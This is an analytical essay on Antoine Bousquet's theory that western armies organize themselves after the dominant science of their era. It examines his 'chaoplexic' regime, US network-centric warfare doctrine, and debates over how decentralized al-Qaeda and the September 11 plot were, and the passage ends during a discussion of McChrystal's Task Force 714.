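# Antoine Bousquet on chaoplexic warfare and decentralized armed forces

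## Bousquet's argument: four sciences, four ways of organizing an army

Antoine Bousquet, an associate professor of political science at the Swedish Defence University, studies war alongside the history of science and technology. He argues that western armies have organized themselves on the model of the dominant science of their day, and that the science of chaos and complexity is now leading them towards decentralized networks. He makes this argument in the article *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization* (2008) and at greater length in *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, his 2007 doctoral thesis, which became a book in 2009.

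Bousquet starts from the problem of disorder. Battle tends to break armies up, and the side that holds together while its opponent falls apart almost always wins. Commanders therefore want to know what the enemy intends, how the ground and weather will affect the fighting, and what their own troops are doing. The military historian Martin van Creveld, on whom Bousquet relies heavily, called the history of command an "endless quest for certainty". Governments also want predictability, because they use force to achieve goals and cannot choose it sensibly without some idea of its effects. Scientists similarly look for regularities beneath nature's apparent noise, which allow prediction and, through technology, control. Bousquet argues that soldiers who admired the scientists' successes adopted their picture of how the world works along with their instruments, and shaped armies to match that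 picture.

He divides the modern era into four "regimes", periods in which one science and one technology shape military thinking.

| Regime | Technology | Scientific ideas | Form of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (17th and 18th centuries) | Clock | Force, matter in motion, geometry | Close-order drill, rigid formations |
| Thermodynamic (19th century to 1945) | Engine | Energy, entropy, probability | Mass mobilization, industrial war |
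| Cybernetic (Cold War) | Computer | Information, negative feedback, stability | Central command and control, automation |
| Chaoplexic (late 20th century onwards) | Network | Non-linearity, positive feedback, self-organization, emergence | Decentralization, swarming |

### From the clock to the computer

Newton's followers saw the universe as matter moving under fixed laws, and believed that anyone who knew its exact state at one moment could in principle calculate its whole past and future. Clockwork was the finest machinery of the time, and writers used it as a model for the planets, animals and the well-run monarchy. Frederick the Great of Prussia came closest to building an army on this model. The Prussian regulations of 1743 divided musket handling into separate movements, including thirteen just to raise the weapon to the shoulder, and soldiers rehearsed the sequence until it became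 automatic. They marched at 75 steps a minute, even off duty. Frederick timed their firing with his watch. Elite troops could fire seven blank rounds a minute, but at most three live rounds in battle. The commander had to settle the plan before the first shot because his soldiers had no freedom to depart from it.

Goethe, who saw these troops in Berlin in 1778, wrote of a "huge clockwork". But it is doubtful how much of the drill came from physics. Bousquet himself gives practical reasons for it: muskets were so inaccurate that they worked best in volleys, battlefields were too loud and smoky for fresh orders, and professional soldiers were always liable to desert. Maurice of Nassau, who introduced systematic drill to the Dutch army, died in 1625, more than sixty years before Newton published his laws of motion. These points don't contradict Bousquet's argument, because he does not claim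 strict causation. He writes of "resonance" between science and war, in which each strengthens the other and neither has to come first. This claim is weaker than saying that the science produced the army, and it is harder to test.

The steam engine turned physicists' attention to energy. They found that one form of energy converts into another, that some of it always dissipates into disorder (entropy), and that such processes run in one direction only. Physicists began to use probability, and exact prediction lost some of its standing. War in this regime meant gathering and releasing ever more energy. Bousquet counts popular passion as energy along with coal and explosives, so he includes Napoleon's armies even though they had no engines. Military supplies also shifted from food and fodder toward industrial goods. In 1870–71 food and fodder made up over nine-tenths of what the German army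 consumed, while in 1916 ammunition, engineering materials and other equipment made up two-thirds of the supplies of a British division.

Governments centralized whole economies to keep those supplies moving, but the German army decentralized decisions on the battlefield. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had argued that friction and fog are part of war and that no plan removes them. German commanders in the two world wars adopted *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, in which the superior sets the objective and the subordinate decides how to reach it. In Bousquet's account, decentralization therefore appears decades before complexity science existed.

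Cybernetics grew out of wartime work on automatic anti-aircraft guns. Its founders studied systems that correct themselves by negative feedback, as a thermostat does when it measures the gap between the actual and desired temperature and acts to close it. During the Cold War, the American armed forces would have had very little time to react to a nuclear attack, and they built large computer systems on this principle. In *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war*, a 2022 Swedish Defence University interview, Bousquet says that "control" in the new phrase "command and control" meant that headquarters continuously received reports and adjusted its orders. Analysts also tried to reduce military choices to calculations of cost and effect, especially under Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s.

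General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, described the intended result in a speech in October 1969. He said data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target the enemy "almost instantaneously", and he expected "the automated battlefield" within ten years.

Between 1967 and 1972 the US Air Force spent nearly $1 billion a year on Operation Igloo White, which scattered sensors for sound, heat, vibration and the smell of urine along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route into South Vietnam. The sensors sent signals to a control centre in Thailand, which sent aircraft to the targets. The number of trucks reported destroyed in 1970 exceeded the number the Americans believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese had learned to fool the sensors, and in 1972 they fought major tank and artillery operations in the South while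 official statistics still showed a 90% success rate for Igloo White.

Bousquet finds the same trouble throughout the war. As commanders received more information from below, their picture of the war got worse. The US army had one radio set for every 4.5 soldiers, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War. The traffic overwhelmed headquarters, so reports of enemy positions often arrived too late to use. Infantry units under pressure to meet targets for enemy dead also inflated their counts.

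He does not claim that this alone lost the war, which he thinks the United States ultimately lost for political reasons. He also grants that a similar centralized method worked very well against Iraq in 1991, when Saddam Hussein fought a conventional war in open desert with an even more rigid army. His case against cybernetic warfare therefore applies much more to a dispersed enemy in complicated surroundings than to a tank army on a plain.

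### The science of chaos and complexity

The name of the fourth regime comes from "chaoplexity", a term the science writer John Horgan coined sceptically in his book *The End of Science* (1996). In *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, Horgan (2024) repeats his judgement that researchers on chaos and complexity produced some memorable ideas but no new fundamental laws of nature. He explains in *A Talk by John Horgan* that he put the two fields under one word because dozens of books and scores of conversations had shown him no significant difference between them. Bousquet cites Horgan's book for the term and admits that complexity is hard to define, but he does not adopt most of Horgan's doubts.

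Both fields study non-linear systems. In a linear system the output is proportional to the input, and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so a mathematician can break the problem up, solve the pieces and add the answers together. A non-linear system lacks one or both of these properties. Scientists long preferred linear equations because they could solve them. Computers changed this by making it easy to apply a non-linear rule repeatedly and see what happened. Farmer, in *The Revolutionary Discovery of Chaos*, credits a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with bringing the subject together. Surprisingly, a fixed rule with no element of chance can generate behaviour that nobody can forecast far ahead.

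A small calculation, which is not Bousquet's, shows why. The rule x → 4x(1−x) takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself and then by four, and repeats the process with the result. From 0.2000 it gives 0.6400, then 0.9216, then 0.2890. From 0.2001 it gives nearly the same values at first. After five steps the two sequences are at about 0.585 and 0.581, after ten at about 0.148 and 0.249, and after thirteen at close to zero and about 0.743.

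This is sensitivity to initial conditions. On average the gap doubles at each step until it is as wide as the range allows, so sensors that measure the starting point ten times more precisely extend the useful forecast by only about three steps. Bousquet's standard example is the weather. The next few steps of a chaotic system are still predictable, and its overall pattern is often recognizable even when its exact state at a given date can't be predicted.

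The other half of the science concerns how order forms. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, whereas negative feedback shrinks it. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder and louder. The early cyberneticists treated positive feedback mostly as a fault. Later researchers saw it as a way for a system to move from an old state to a new one, and they used it to explain self-organization, the growth of order from local interactions among many units with no central direction. An ant responds only to its neighbours and to scent trails and knows nothing about the state of the colony, yet the colony behaves as though it were well informed. Behaviour that the whole system shows but none of its parts do is called emergent.

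John Holland, a complexity theorist, gave the name "complex adaptive system" to a network of many agents that act at the same time, react to one another and learn from experience. Control is widely dispersed in such systems, which include ecosystems and stock markets. Some researchers added that they adapt best at the "edge of chaos", between frozen order and turbulence. Scientific American (1995) reported that this idea was the most widely promoted definition of complexity, and Horgan has counted more than thirty others.

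None of these researchers rejected hierarchy entirely. Negative feedback still has to stop runaway growth from destroying the system. Bousquet quotes Farmer, who thought that evolution needs "a hierarchy of control" with information moving both up and down.

### From the science to the army

Bousquet argues that because war is non-linear, small events can have large effects, and no headquarters can foresee them all. A central plan will therefore fail to cover some situations; top-down systems, in the words of the biologist Christopher Langton, are "forever running into combinations of events they don't know how to handle". Units that act on what they can see do not have to wait for the centre to work out an answer, and the force can survive the loss of any one of them. Bousquet uses the term chaoplexic warfare for the idea that an army should organize itself to tolerate uncertainty and even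 benefit from it. He writes that decentralized self-organizing systems are "inherently better equipped" than centralized ones to deal with limited predictability.

"Inherently" is too strong. A platoon may be no better than headquarters at seeing far ahead, and sensible local decisions may add up to a collapse, as when each unit in a line withdraws because its neighbour has. Langton was talking about systems in general, not about armies. Horgan's complaint about the whole field applies here too. He argues that generating intricate patterns from simple rules on a computer does not show that brains or stock markets run on simple rules. War, unlike the weather, also involves an enemy. Bousquet notes, following Clausewitz, that this opponent reacts and tries to deceive, which would make war hard to predict even if it were not mathematically chaotic.

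Military history supports his conclusion better than the analogy does. Van Creveld argued that an army without enough information for its task can either process more information or reduce the amount it needs. It can reduce that amount by rehearsing everything beforehand, as Frederick did, or by dividing the task among semi-autonomous units. In van Creveld's reading of the record, dividing the task has consistently worked better than rehearsing or processing more information, a finding that does not depend on chaos theory.

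Bousquet's argument thus contains three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- **Historical:** the science of each period shaped military doctrine. The evidence is what soldiers wrote and whom they cited. It is much more direct for the 1990s, when American officers appealed to complexity theory by name, than for Prussia.
- **Evaluative:** the doctrine that armed forces actually adopted, chiefly the Pentagon's network-centric warfare, applied the science badly and kept many cybernetic habits. Testing this means comparing the doctrine with the science.
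- **Practical:** decentralized forces do better under uncertainty. Only results in war can settle this. An army might follow complexity science faithfully and lose, or win with a loose organization and no theory at all.

Bousquet's practical claim is in tension with his stated purpose. In the conclusion of the thesis, he says he set out to trace a history "rather than to offer any prescriptions" about how to fight. He then draws general practical lessons, which it is fair to judge as prescriptions. He writes that armies should build a tolerance for uncertainty into their organization, and that attempts to run the whole of war as a production process defeat themselves. He also warns governments that faith in the predictability of force makes war look more attractive than it is, and gives the invasion of Iraq as an example.

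### Two objections

Bousquet matches each of four sciences with a machine and a kind of army, a scheme that is suspiciously tidy. A *Wired* reviewer quoted by the publisher of *The Scientific Way of Warfare* warned that the book's broad sweep might frustrate readers who want more detailed military history. The evidence for the later regimes is also narrow. *Damage, Unincorporated, Part Two*, a review essay in The Disorder of Things, criticizes Bousquet's account for treating "war" as the battlespace seen by American soldiers and generals.

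Bousquet concedes much of the criticism that his scheme is too tidy. He calls his periods "speculative" and says that old practices survive into new regimes; for example, armies still drill recruits, as Frederick's did. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), he says that regimes "overlay one another" and points to the war in Ukraine, where trenches and heavy artillery coexist with drone swarms and cyber-attacks. He also rejects the idea that history runs from centralization to decentralization. In his view, armies move between the two, but none can fully decentralize because a state's armed forces need a hierarchy. He told the Swedish Defence University that a fully chaoplexic army might stop obeying the state, and that perhaps nobody should want one.

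The reply makes Bousquet's history more believable but his theory less informative, because if every regime can contain every practice, knowing the period does little to predict how a given army will fight. German mission tactics then look less like an anomaly than like another swing between the poles. The theory is left with a claim about emphasis, that in each period one picture of the world had the most prestige and soldiers who wanted to reform their armies drew on it.

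The other objection is that Bousquet studies the chaoplexic regime critically while relying on its own ideas, such as networks, mutual influence and the absence of a single cause. He raised this problem himself with E-International Relations. He at first worried that it was a fatal contradiction, but now calls it an "inevitable paradox" because people can only think with the concepts of their time. His remedy is to keep questioning those concepts while using them.

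This seems right as a remark about scholarship, but it gives less support to the evaluative claim. When Bousquet faults a doctrine for failing to break with cybernetics, he judges it against a proper understanding of chaoplexity, which assumes that chaoplexity is a good guide to war. Someone who shares Horgan's doubts could agree that the Pentagon misread complexity science and still ask why a correct reading would have served it better.

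## Network-centric warfare: did the US military decentralize?

Network-centric warfare began in the US Navy in the late 1990s and soon became official Pentagon doctrine. Its central idea is to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons in one information network, so that units can coordinate without waiting for orders. Its proponents cited complexity theory, which makes it the best case for testing Bousquet's claims about the chaoplexic regime. He concludes that they borrowed the language of complexity but kept much of the cybernetic approach of central control through computers.

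### Boyd and the Marine Corps

In Bousquet's account, the most prominent pioneer of chaoplexic warfare is John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who helped develop the F-15 and F-16. Boyd published very little and spread his ideas mostly through briefings. His best-known idea is the OODA loop, an account of how people make decisions in combat. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by interpreting what he sees, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result.

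Boyd's OODA loop resembles the feedback loop of a thermostat but adds orientation, which Boyd considered the most important stage. Orientation depends on a person's culture and past experience, and it affects what they notice and decide. Boyd insisted that people must be ready to take their picture of the world apart and build a new one. A thermostat cannot do this, so it keeps heating the room when someone leaves a window open. In his 1976 paper *Destruction and Creation*, Boyd argued that people who keep refining a fixed picture from the inside only increase its mismatch with reality.

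Boyd's followers say that a fighter wins by getting "inside" the opponent's loop. A fighter can do this by acting faster, or by varying the rhythm and acting unpredictably so that the opponent keeps relying on an outdated picture of the situation.

Bousquet finds Boyd's loop strikingly similar to the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's account of complex adaptive systems, which also build a model of their surroundings and revise it. But Boyd did not get the idea from complexity science. His 1976 paper relied on the second law of thermodynamics, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, all of which predate the Second World War. He studied chaos theory later, and the Marine Corps archives hold his heavily annotated copy of James Gleick's popular book on it.

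The Marine Corps was the first organization to adopt Boyd's ideas. He helped develop its 1989 manual *Warfighting*, which advises commanders to impose "a general framework of order on the disorder" rather than try to control each event. The 1996 manual *Command and Control* likens a military organization to a living organism that constantly adjusts to its surroundings. Bousquet quotes both as clear signs of chaoplexity's influence.

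The dates support him for the second manual but not for the first. Marinus reports in *Maneuverist No. 3*, a Marine Corps Gazette article, that complexity science reached the Corps's senior generals through workshops that began in September 1994. M. Mitchell Waldrop, who wrote a well-known book on complexity, was one of the consultants. The Corps then sponsored a study of complexity in land warfare and formed a lasting relationship with the Santa Fe Institute, the main centre for the field. The 1997 revision of *Warfighting* added passages on non-linearity and complexity but kept the basic theory of the 1989 edition. Marinus writes that the new sciences "strongly confirm" what the Marines already believed. Complexity science mostly gave them vocabulary and confidence for a choice they had already made.

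### How the network is supposed to work

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka presented network-centric warfare in a 1998 article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. They wrote that military operations are enormously complex, and that "complexity theory tells us that such enterprises organize best from the bottom-up". In 2001 the Pentagon set up an Office of Force Transformation with Cebrowski as its director.

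The doctrine depends on a chain of cause and effect:

1. The armed forces connect their sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Previously a ship or aircraft kept most of what its own sensors detected, and its crew usually passed on the rest by voice.
2. Computers combine the data into a common operational picture, a single display of where friendly and enemy forces are.
3. Units that see the same picture and know the commander's overall aim come to understand the situation in the same way. The doctrine's authors call this shared awareness.
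4. The units use this awareness to coordinate directly with one another, which is self-synchronization.
5. The whole force acts faster because it no longer has to stop while headquarters gathers reports and issues new orders.

Cebrowski and Garstka compared traditional operations to a staircase. Units fight, pause while commanders arrange the next move, then fight again, and the enemy can recover during each pause. Cebrowski and Garstka expected self-synchronization to remove the pauses, turning the staircase into a smooth curve. Suppose three companies are advancing and an enemy column turns onto a side road. Under the old system, the company that sees it tells headquarters, which works out where the other two are and orders one of them to block the road. With the network, the nearest company sees the column on its screen, sees that no other company is closer, and moves to block the road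 without waiting for an order.

David Alberts and Richard Hayes drew a more general conclusion in *Power to the Edge* (2003), which the Department of Defense published. They argued that nobody can impose control on a complex adaptive system, particularly one with many independent actors, and that the best a commander can do is set up initial conditions likely to produce the desired behaviour.

### Influence or vocabulary?

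These ideas came from business as well as complexity theory. Cebrowski and Garstka wrote during the internet boom and pointed to companies that had grown rich by using networks. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected that they relied on business studies to show that information systems would dominate war.

Sean Lawson of the University of Utah examines the question at length in his book *Nonlinear Science and Warfare*, where he calls the military's adoption of non-linear science its "enlistment". In an article on the Cold War background, Lawson argues that the turn to chaos and complexity developed out of the systems science that the US military had used since the 1940s but never fully trusted, and so was not a radical break. He also identifies a direct personal link between the science and doctrine in Major John Schmitt, the main writer of several Marine Corps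 manuals, who spoke at a conference on complexity and national security.

In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, an interview for a Pentagon research programme, Lawson (2020) describes two military readings of the science in the late 1990s. One group concluded that because nobody can fully predict or control events, armed forces should be resilient and able to adapt. The other thought that the United States could act so fast that it would drive the chaos and leave everyone else to react. If the science could support both conclusions, it did not determine either.

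Cebrowski's later speeches belong to the second group. Lawson (2019), in *Systems, Complexity & Networks in U.S. Military Thought*, quotes him as saying in 2003 that small changes in initial conditions can profoundly change the outcome of a war, so the ability to alter them "has enormous power". Lawson replies that such effects are fundamentally unpredictable.

The rule x → 4x(1−x) shows the flaw in Cebrowski's inference. Adding 0.0001 to its starting value soon transforms the result, but to choose that change for a particular result, someone would have to know the rule exactly and the starting value to at least four decimal places. A commander who changes the initial conditions of a war can expect a different outcome but cannot know whether it will be better. Alberts and Hayes face a milder version of this problem, since they too expect commanders to choose conditions that lead to the behaviour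 they want.

Lawson's history supports Bousquet in that it helps to explain why Cold War habits survived in the new doctrine. But if complexity science itself entered the military as a continuation of Cold War systems thinking, the line between the cybernetic and chaoplexic regimes is less clear than Bousquet suggests.

### Does more information remove uncertainty?

Cebrowski and Garstka wrote that information becomes more valuable as it approaches "100% relevant content, 100% accuracy, and zero time delay". Bousquet objects that this treats uncertainty as a shortage of data. He concedes that the doctrine may still work despite the limits chaos sets on long-range forecasts, because short-range forecasts may be enough. His stronger objection, which does not depend on chaos theory, is that enemies deceive sensors, reports contradict one another, and two units can interpret the same display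 differently.

His main example is NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999. The Serbs used cheap decoys and camouflage, and switched on their equipment only briefly to avoid detection. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found the wrecks of 14 tanks, although NATO had first confirmed 120 strikes. They found 18 armoured personnel carriers instead of 220, and 20 artillery pieces instead of 450.

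NATO had already published a revised count in September 1999, which listed hits on 93 tanks. A hit does not always leave a wreck, and the Serbs could have towed damaged vehicles away, so the true number destroyed may lie between 14 and 93. Even the higher figure is well below 120. The episode is good evidence that a well-equipped force can be confidently wrong about what it has destroyed. It does not test self-synchronization, because senior commanders ran the air campaign centrally.

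Bousquet also accuses the doctrine's supporters of reducing Boyd's loop to speed. In 2003 General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that better systems would let US forces "observe, decide, and act" faster than an adversary. He left out orientation. One sentence proves little, but Chuck Spinney, a close collaborator of Boyd, made the same complaint about the whole design. He argued that it depended on predicting what enemy forces would look like to the sensors, so an enemy who behaved unexpectedly could make it fail. A force that goes through the loop faster without reconsidering its understanding of the situation will make the same mistake sooner. Lawson agrees that speed is useful in a duel between aircraft, but he thinks the emphasis on speed misled the United States when officials applied it to foreign policy after 2001.

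In principle, a faster network could give commanders more time to think. If a battalion receives reports in two minutes instead of twenty, its commander gains eighteen minutes. Bousquet complains that supporters of network-centric warfare wanted to use that time to act sooner.

### Who uses the picture?

Bousquet's most practical criticism is that the technology makes it easier than ever for senior officers to micromanage, because a network that shows a sergeant the whole battlefield can also show a general what the sergeant is doing. Alberts, Garstka and two colleagues, among the doctrine's leading authors, acknowledged in 2001 that moving more information faster makes centralized decisions more feasible, and that senior headquarters might sometimes have better information than the unit in the field.

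German commanders in the world wars delegated decisions because they assumed that the officer on the spot knew more than they did. If headquarters knows more, the usual reason for delegating disappears. Units may also see only the information their superiors choose to release. Thomas Barnett, who later wrote with Cebrowski, warned in 1999 that the shared display could become a "command-manipulated virtual reality".

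During the war in Afghanistan, Predator drones sent live video to US Central Command in Florida and to the Pentagon. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2002 that the video gave soldiers on the ground little useful information and sometimes encouraged senior staffs to micromanage the fighting. This shows that the temptation to micromanage was real, but it is one newspaper's account of a new device early in a war, and it doesn't show how often staffs interfered or whether they did much harm. A supporter of the doctrine could also reply that the network was incomplete and should have given soldiers more useful information.

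Supporters pointed to the same war as a success. Cebrowski wrote in *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a 2005 booklet from the Office of Force Transformation, that progress was "evident in Afghanistan, Iraq, and elsewhere". US forces had overthrown the Afghan and Iraqi governments quickly, but they also had command of the air and far better weapons than their opponents. It is therefore unclear from these victories how much the network contributed, or whether junior officers used it to act on their own initiative.

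Bousquet adds that relying on one shared network, which the Pentagon called the Global Information Grid, creates an obvious target. An enemy who disrupted it would deprive every unit of its picture of the battlefield at once. Troops who had always worked from that picture might also have lost the skill of acting on scraps of local information. This undermines one of the main reasons for decentralizing, that the force should be able to keep fighting when communications fail.

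### What ants know

Bousquet's deepest criticism is that the doctrine reverses the way self-organization works in nature. Ants work from local cues alone, and a colony finds a short path to food because thousands of them do so at once. In network-centric warfare, units are supposed to organize themselves only after the system has collected information from everywhere and built a picture of the whole. Bousquet argues that this "assumes a centralisation of information" before any decentralized action can begin.

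Bousquet is right that Cebrowski and Garstka could not properly claim that complexity theory supported self-synchronization through a global picture, because the systems they appealed to have no such picture. But this doesn't show that the doctrine lacks military value. Soldiers, unlike ants, can read maps, so an army has no reason to give up a useful map just because ants manage without one. Bousquet himself says that he does not dismiss the benefits of shared awareness.

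The complexity theorist Yaneer Bar-Yam distinguished two kinds of military network. In one, units act on their own and coordinate through self-organization, as insects in a swarm or cells in the immune system do. In the other, decision-makers receive data from sensors and direct large forces, much as the brain directs the muscles. The second kind is still a hierarchy, however many data links it has. Both may use identical equipment, so an army's radios and screens don't show which kind it has built.

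Bar-Yam also explained when each one works. A person can process only a limited amount of information, so if one commander coordinates all the large units, their joint actions cannot be more complicated than that commander can handle. Hierarchy therefore works well for getting thousands of people to do something fairly simple, as in a tank battle on a plain. It works badly in cities, jungles and mountains, where many small groups have to do different things at once. This is a better argument for decentralization than the comparison with ants, because it explains why and when decentralization works.

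Kramer (2016), who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, objects from the opposite direction in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of “organizational choice”…*. He thinks the theory underestimates hierarchy. Dividing an organization into parts limits how much each part needs to know about the others. If every unit has a link to every other unit, ten units have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950. Kramer argues that full mutual adjustment could work only in extremely small networks whose members process information perfectly.

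Kramer also points out that the theory assumes "loose coupling", which means that what one unit does has little effect on the rest. One of its standard examples is the bakeries of a large city, which feed everyone without a central plan. A bakery can usually change its hours without endangering the others, but an infantry company that moves without warning may walk into its own side's artillery fire. Kramer argues that military units depend on each other in many such ways, and that some of these dependencies remain hidden until something goes wrong. His objection applies to Bousquet's preferred form of organization as well as to the Pentagon's, although Bousquet accepts that armies need some hierarchy.

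### The middle ground

Van Creveld's two remedies for a lack of information were to process more of it or to need less. Bousquet observes that proponents of network-centric warfare tried both, seeking a huge increase in the flow of information and a decentralized force. He considers this contradictory because the main advantage of decentralized units is that they can work with little information.

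Alberts, Garstka and Frederick Stein, who developed the doctrine, saw it as a compromise. They wrote that networks allowed armed forces to explore "the vast middle ground" between top-down command and small units that rely only on their own resources. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two of the earliest American advocates of networked forces, likewise argued that the real gains come from combining decentralization with "topsight", a central view of the whole.

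This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since a general could see everything and still leave subordinates alone. Bousquet accepts that different arrangements may suit different conditions, but he doubts that the US military hierarchy will restrain itself, citing its past record. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how senior officers behave when they can watch a battle live. The Predator report supports Bousquet's view, but it isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.

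In 2008 Bousquet judged that in several respects network-centric warfare "has not significantly broken with cybernetic warfare". He was more critical in the 2022 edition of *The Scientific Way of Warfare*. According to the Wavell Room's review, he argues there that hierarchy undermined the promised decentralization and led to more centralization and micromanagement.

Bousquet's case is convincing as a criticism of the written doctrine. He offers much less evidence about how American units actually fought, since he relies mainly on doctrinal texts, other critics and a few episodes. In the thesis he also suggests that the contradictions of network-centric warfare may be only "the birth pangs" of a truly chaoplexic regime. If a successful network would have confirmed that the regime had arrived, and a disappointing one shows only that it is still coming, the American case can't count against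 his account of where warfare is heading.

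## Jihadist networks and the forces that copied them

Bousquet thinks the Pentagon's enemies decentralized better than the Pentagon did. In his 2008 article, he writes that the jihadist networks and insurgents who had tied down the US army in Afghanistan and Iraq were the ones who "truly excelled" at it. Their survival through years of war against far richer armies is the best evidence for his practical claim that decentralized forces cope better with uncertainty.

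Bousquet quotes General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2007, as saying "this enemy is better networked than we are". Bousquet's footnote credits the speech to Cebrowski, who had died two years earlier, but McHale (2007), in *Abizaid says networked force key to success in Iraq*, reports Abizaid making the same point at the conference the footnote names. Abizaid said the insurgents' version of networked command was simply the cell phone. He was asking for more networking of American troops, which gave him a reason to stress the enemy's. He also said US and allied forces had performed well, "never losing a tactical engagement".

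Bousquet's other reason, given in his thesis, is that computer models of swarms, which usually lack a central view of the whole, are closer to jihadist terrorism and insurgency than to American plans for swarming troops.

His article also lists Lebanon among the places where decentralized opponents did well. Arquilla (2008) told Congress that Hezbollah fought Israel in 2006 with many dispersed teams, often of only four to six fighters. But Hezbollah also had a single national leadership, so a force can fight in a decentralized way without being leaderless.

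### Loose, moderate and tight coupling

Bousquet describes al-Qaeda with a distinction he takes from two scholars of leadership, Marion and Uhl-Bien (2003), in *Complexity Theory and Al-Qaeda*. It concerns how far the parts of a network depend on one another and on their leaders:

- In a tightly coupled network, leaders direct what the members do and receive regular reports.
- In a loosely coupled network, each part can function without the others, so the network survives heavy losses.
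- In a moderately coupled network, leaders can give some direction, but the network can still absorb a lot of damage.

In Bousquet's account, jihadist networks before September 2001 combined three degrees of coupling. The wider radical Islamist movement was loosely coupled, individual terrorist cells were tightly coupled, and al-Qaeda's leadership sat between them as a moderately coupled network that supplied money, training and encouragement. This arrangement can help protect a secret organization. If police arrest one member of a five-person cell, they may soon find the other four, but if only one of the five knows anyone outside the cell, they may get no further.

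After the attacks, the United States drove al-Qaeda out of its bases in Afghanistan and killed or captured many of its leaders. Bousquet argues that the remaining leaders blended back into the loose movement and became mainly a symbol. They could claim credit for the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings despite what he called scant evidence that they had organized them.

Marion and Uhl-Bien admit that they lacked the detailed data needed for a rigorous analysis. They also think that secrecy and the movement's size and variety forced this decentralized structure on bin Laden. This matters for Bousquet's practical claim because an organization may decentralize when it is losing and has no other option.

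In a 2012 article, Bousquet used complexity theory to support the idea of "leaderless jihad", a phrase from the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman. He argued that jihadist networks organize themselves from below and can carry out attacks even though each member has only partial, local information. One example was an Algerian network that had formed from the remnants of earlier networks and was broken up by the Spanish authorities in 2004. He also suggested that investigators had made al-Qaeda look more like a single organization than it was. After the 1998 bombings of US embassies in Africa, it was easier to prosecute suspects as members of an organization, under laws written for the mafia.

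The Spanish example shows that a movement can outlive its cells, but since the police dismantled this cell, the example isn't evidence that decentralization protects individual cells.

### Who chose the targets on September 11?

Bousquet's most detailed example is the September 11 plot, which he considers far more decentralized than people first supposed. He relies on statements made in US custody by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the attacks. Mohammed said that the final decision about which plane would hit which target "was entirely in the hands of the pilots", and that he learned of it only in July 2001. Bousquet concludes that bin Laden and other senior figures had "a very limited directing role".

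The statements come from a 58-page document that, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moussaoui trial fills in details of 9/11 plot*, was a key piece of evidence at the sentencing of Zacarias Moussaoui, another al-Qaeda member. But in another passage of the document, quoted in Friends of Flight 93's *Capitol as a Target*, Mohammed said bin Laden told Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, that he "must hit" both towers of the World Trade Center, the Pentagon and the Capitol. Atta could choose additional targets from a list that included the White House.

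Investigators also found that bin Laden played a large part in the planning. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Outline of the 9/11 Plot*, he drew up the first list of targets with Mohammed and al-Qaeda's chief of operations in the spring of 1999. He supplied the first four recruits, and a year later he cancelled a second set of attacks planned for Southeast Asia. When Mohammed wanted to drop a hijacker who had gone home without permission, bin Laden overruled him. The Commission's final report (2004) adds that in late May 2001 bin Laden sent Atta a message to proceed with the targets they had already discussed.

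The hijackers did have some choice. Two days before the attacks, the plotters still disagreed about whether the fourth plane should hit the White House or the Capitol, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *9-11 commission says plot initially involved 10 planes*.

Much of the Commission's account also rests on interrogations. Nobody should be very confident about who said what in Kandahar, because the Commission's staff saw only written reports of the interrogations and found some of the material inconsistent, and the CIA had waterboarded Mohammed. But Bousquet can't rely on Mohammed's remark about the pilots and ignore his remark about bin Laden's orders. Both can be true if bin Laden chose the targets and the pilots divided them among themselves. That arrangement is very close to German mission tactics and fits Bousquet's category of moderate coupling, but it doesn't fit his claim that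 the leaders hardly directed the plot.

### How leaderless was al-Qaeda?

Sageman and Bruce Hoffman, another terrorism scholar, debated this question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2008. Sageman held that the main threat to the West now came from small groups of friends who radicalized one another, without orders from al-Qaeda. Hoffman called this "the myth of grass-roots terrorism" and argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped in Pakistan and were again directing plots.

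Other writers were similarly divided. Project Syndicate's *The Virtual Enemy* had already asserted in 2006 that there was "no master planner or funder" of jihadist terrorism any more. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Al-Qaeda's Persistent Sanctuary* found only sparse evidence for this view and described Afghanistan and Pakistan as the core sanctuary of al-Qaeda's leaders.

The London bombings show why the dispute was hard to settle. Bousquet at first thought the bombers had little connection with al-Qaeda. By 2012 he accepted that two of them had visited Pakistan a few months before the attack and might have received training there. A group of friends can radicalize on its own but still need an organization to teach it how to build a bomb. Sageman may therefore be right about how such groups form but underestimate how much the most dangerous ones needed al-Qaeda.

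Complexity science does not support the leaderless view either, because a complex system can contain a hierarchy. A contributor to War on the Rocks (2013) cites a model of how slums form. Households bargain with developers at the lower level, while politicians at the upper level compete for control of the electoral wards where the land lies. Each level affects the other, sometimes with surprising results despite the hierarchy. Evidence that al-Qaeda behaved as a complex system would therefore not show that it lacked leaders.

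### The American copy

Abizaid's speech included the slogan "It takes a network to beat a network", an idea that Arquilla and Ronfeldt had put forward in the 1990s. Task Force 714, the US counterterrorism force in Iraq that General Stanley McChrystal commanded from 2003, made the best-known attempt to act on this idea. McChrystal later wrote, in Big Think's *Taliban Great Networkers*, that "to defeat a networked enemy we had to become a network ourselves".

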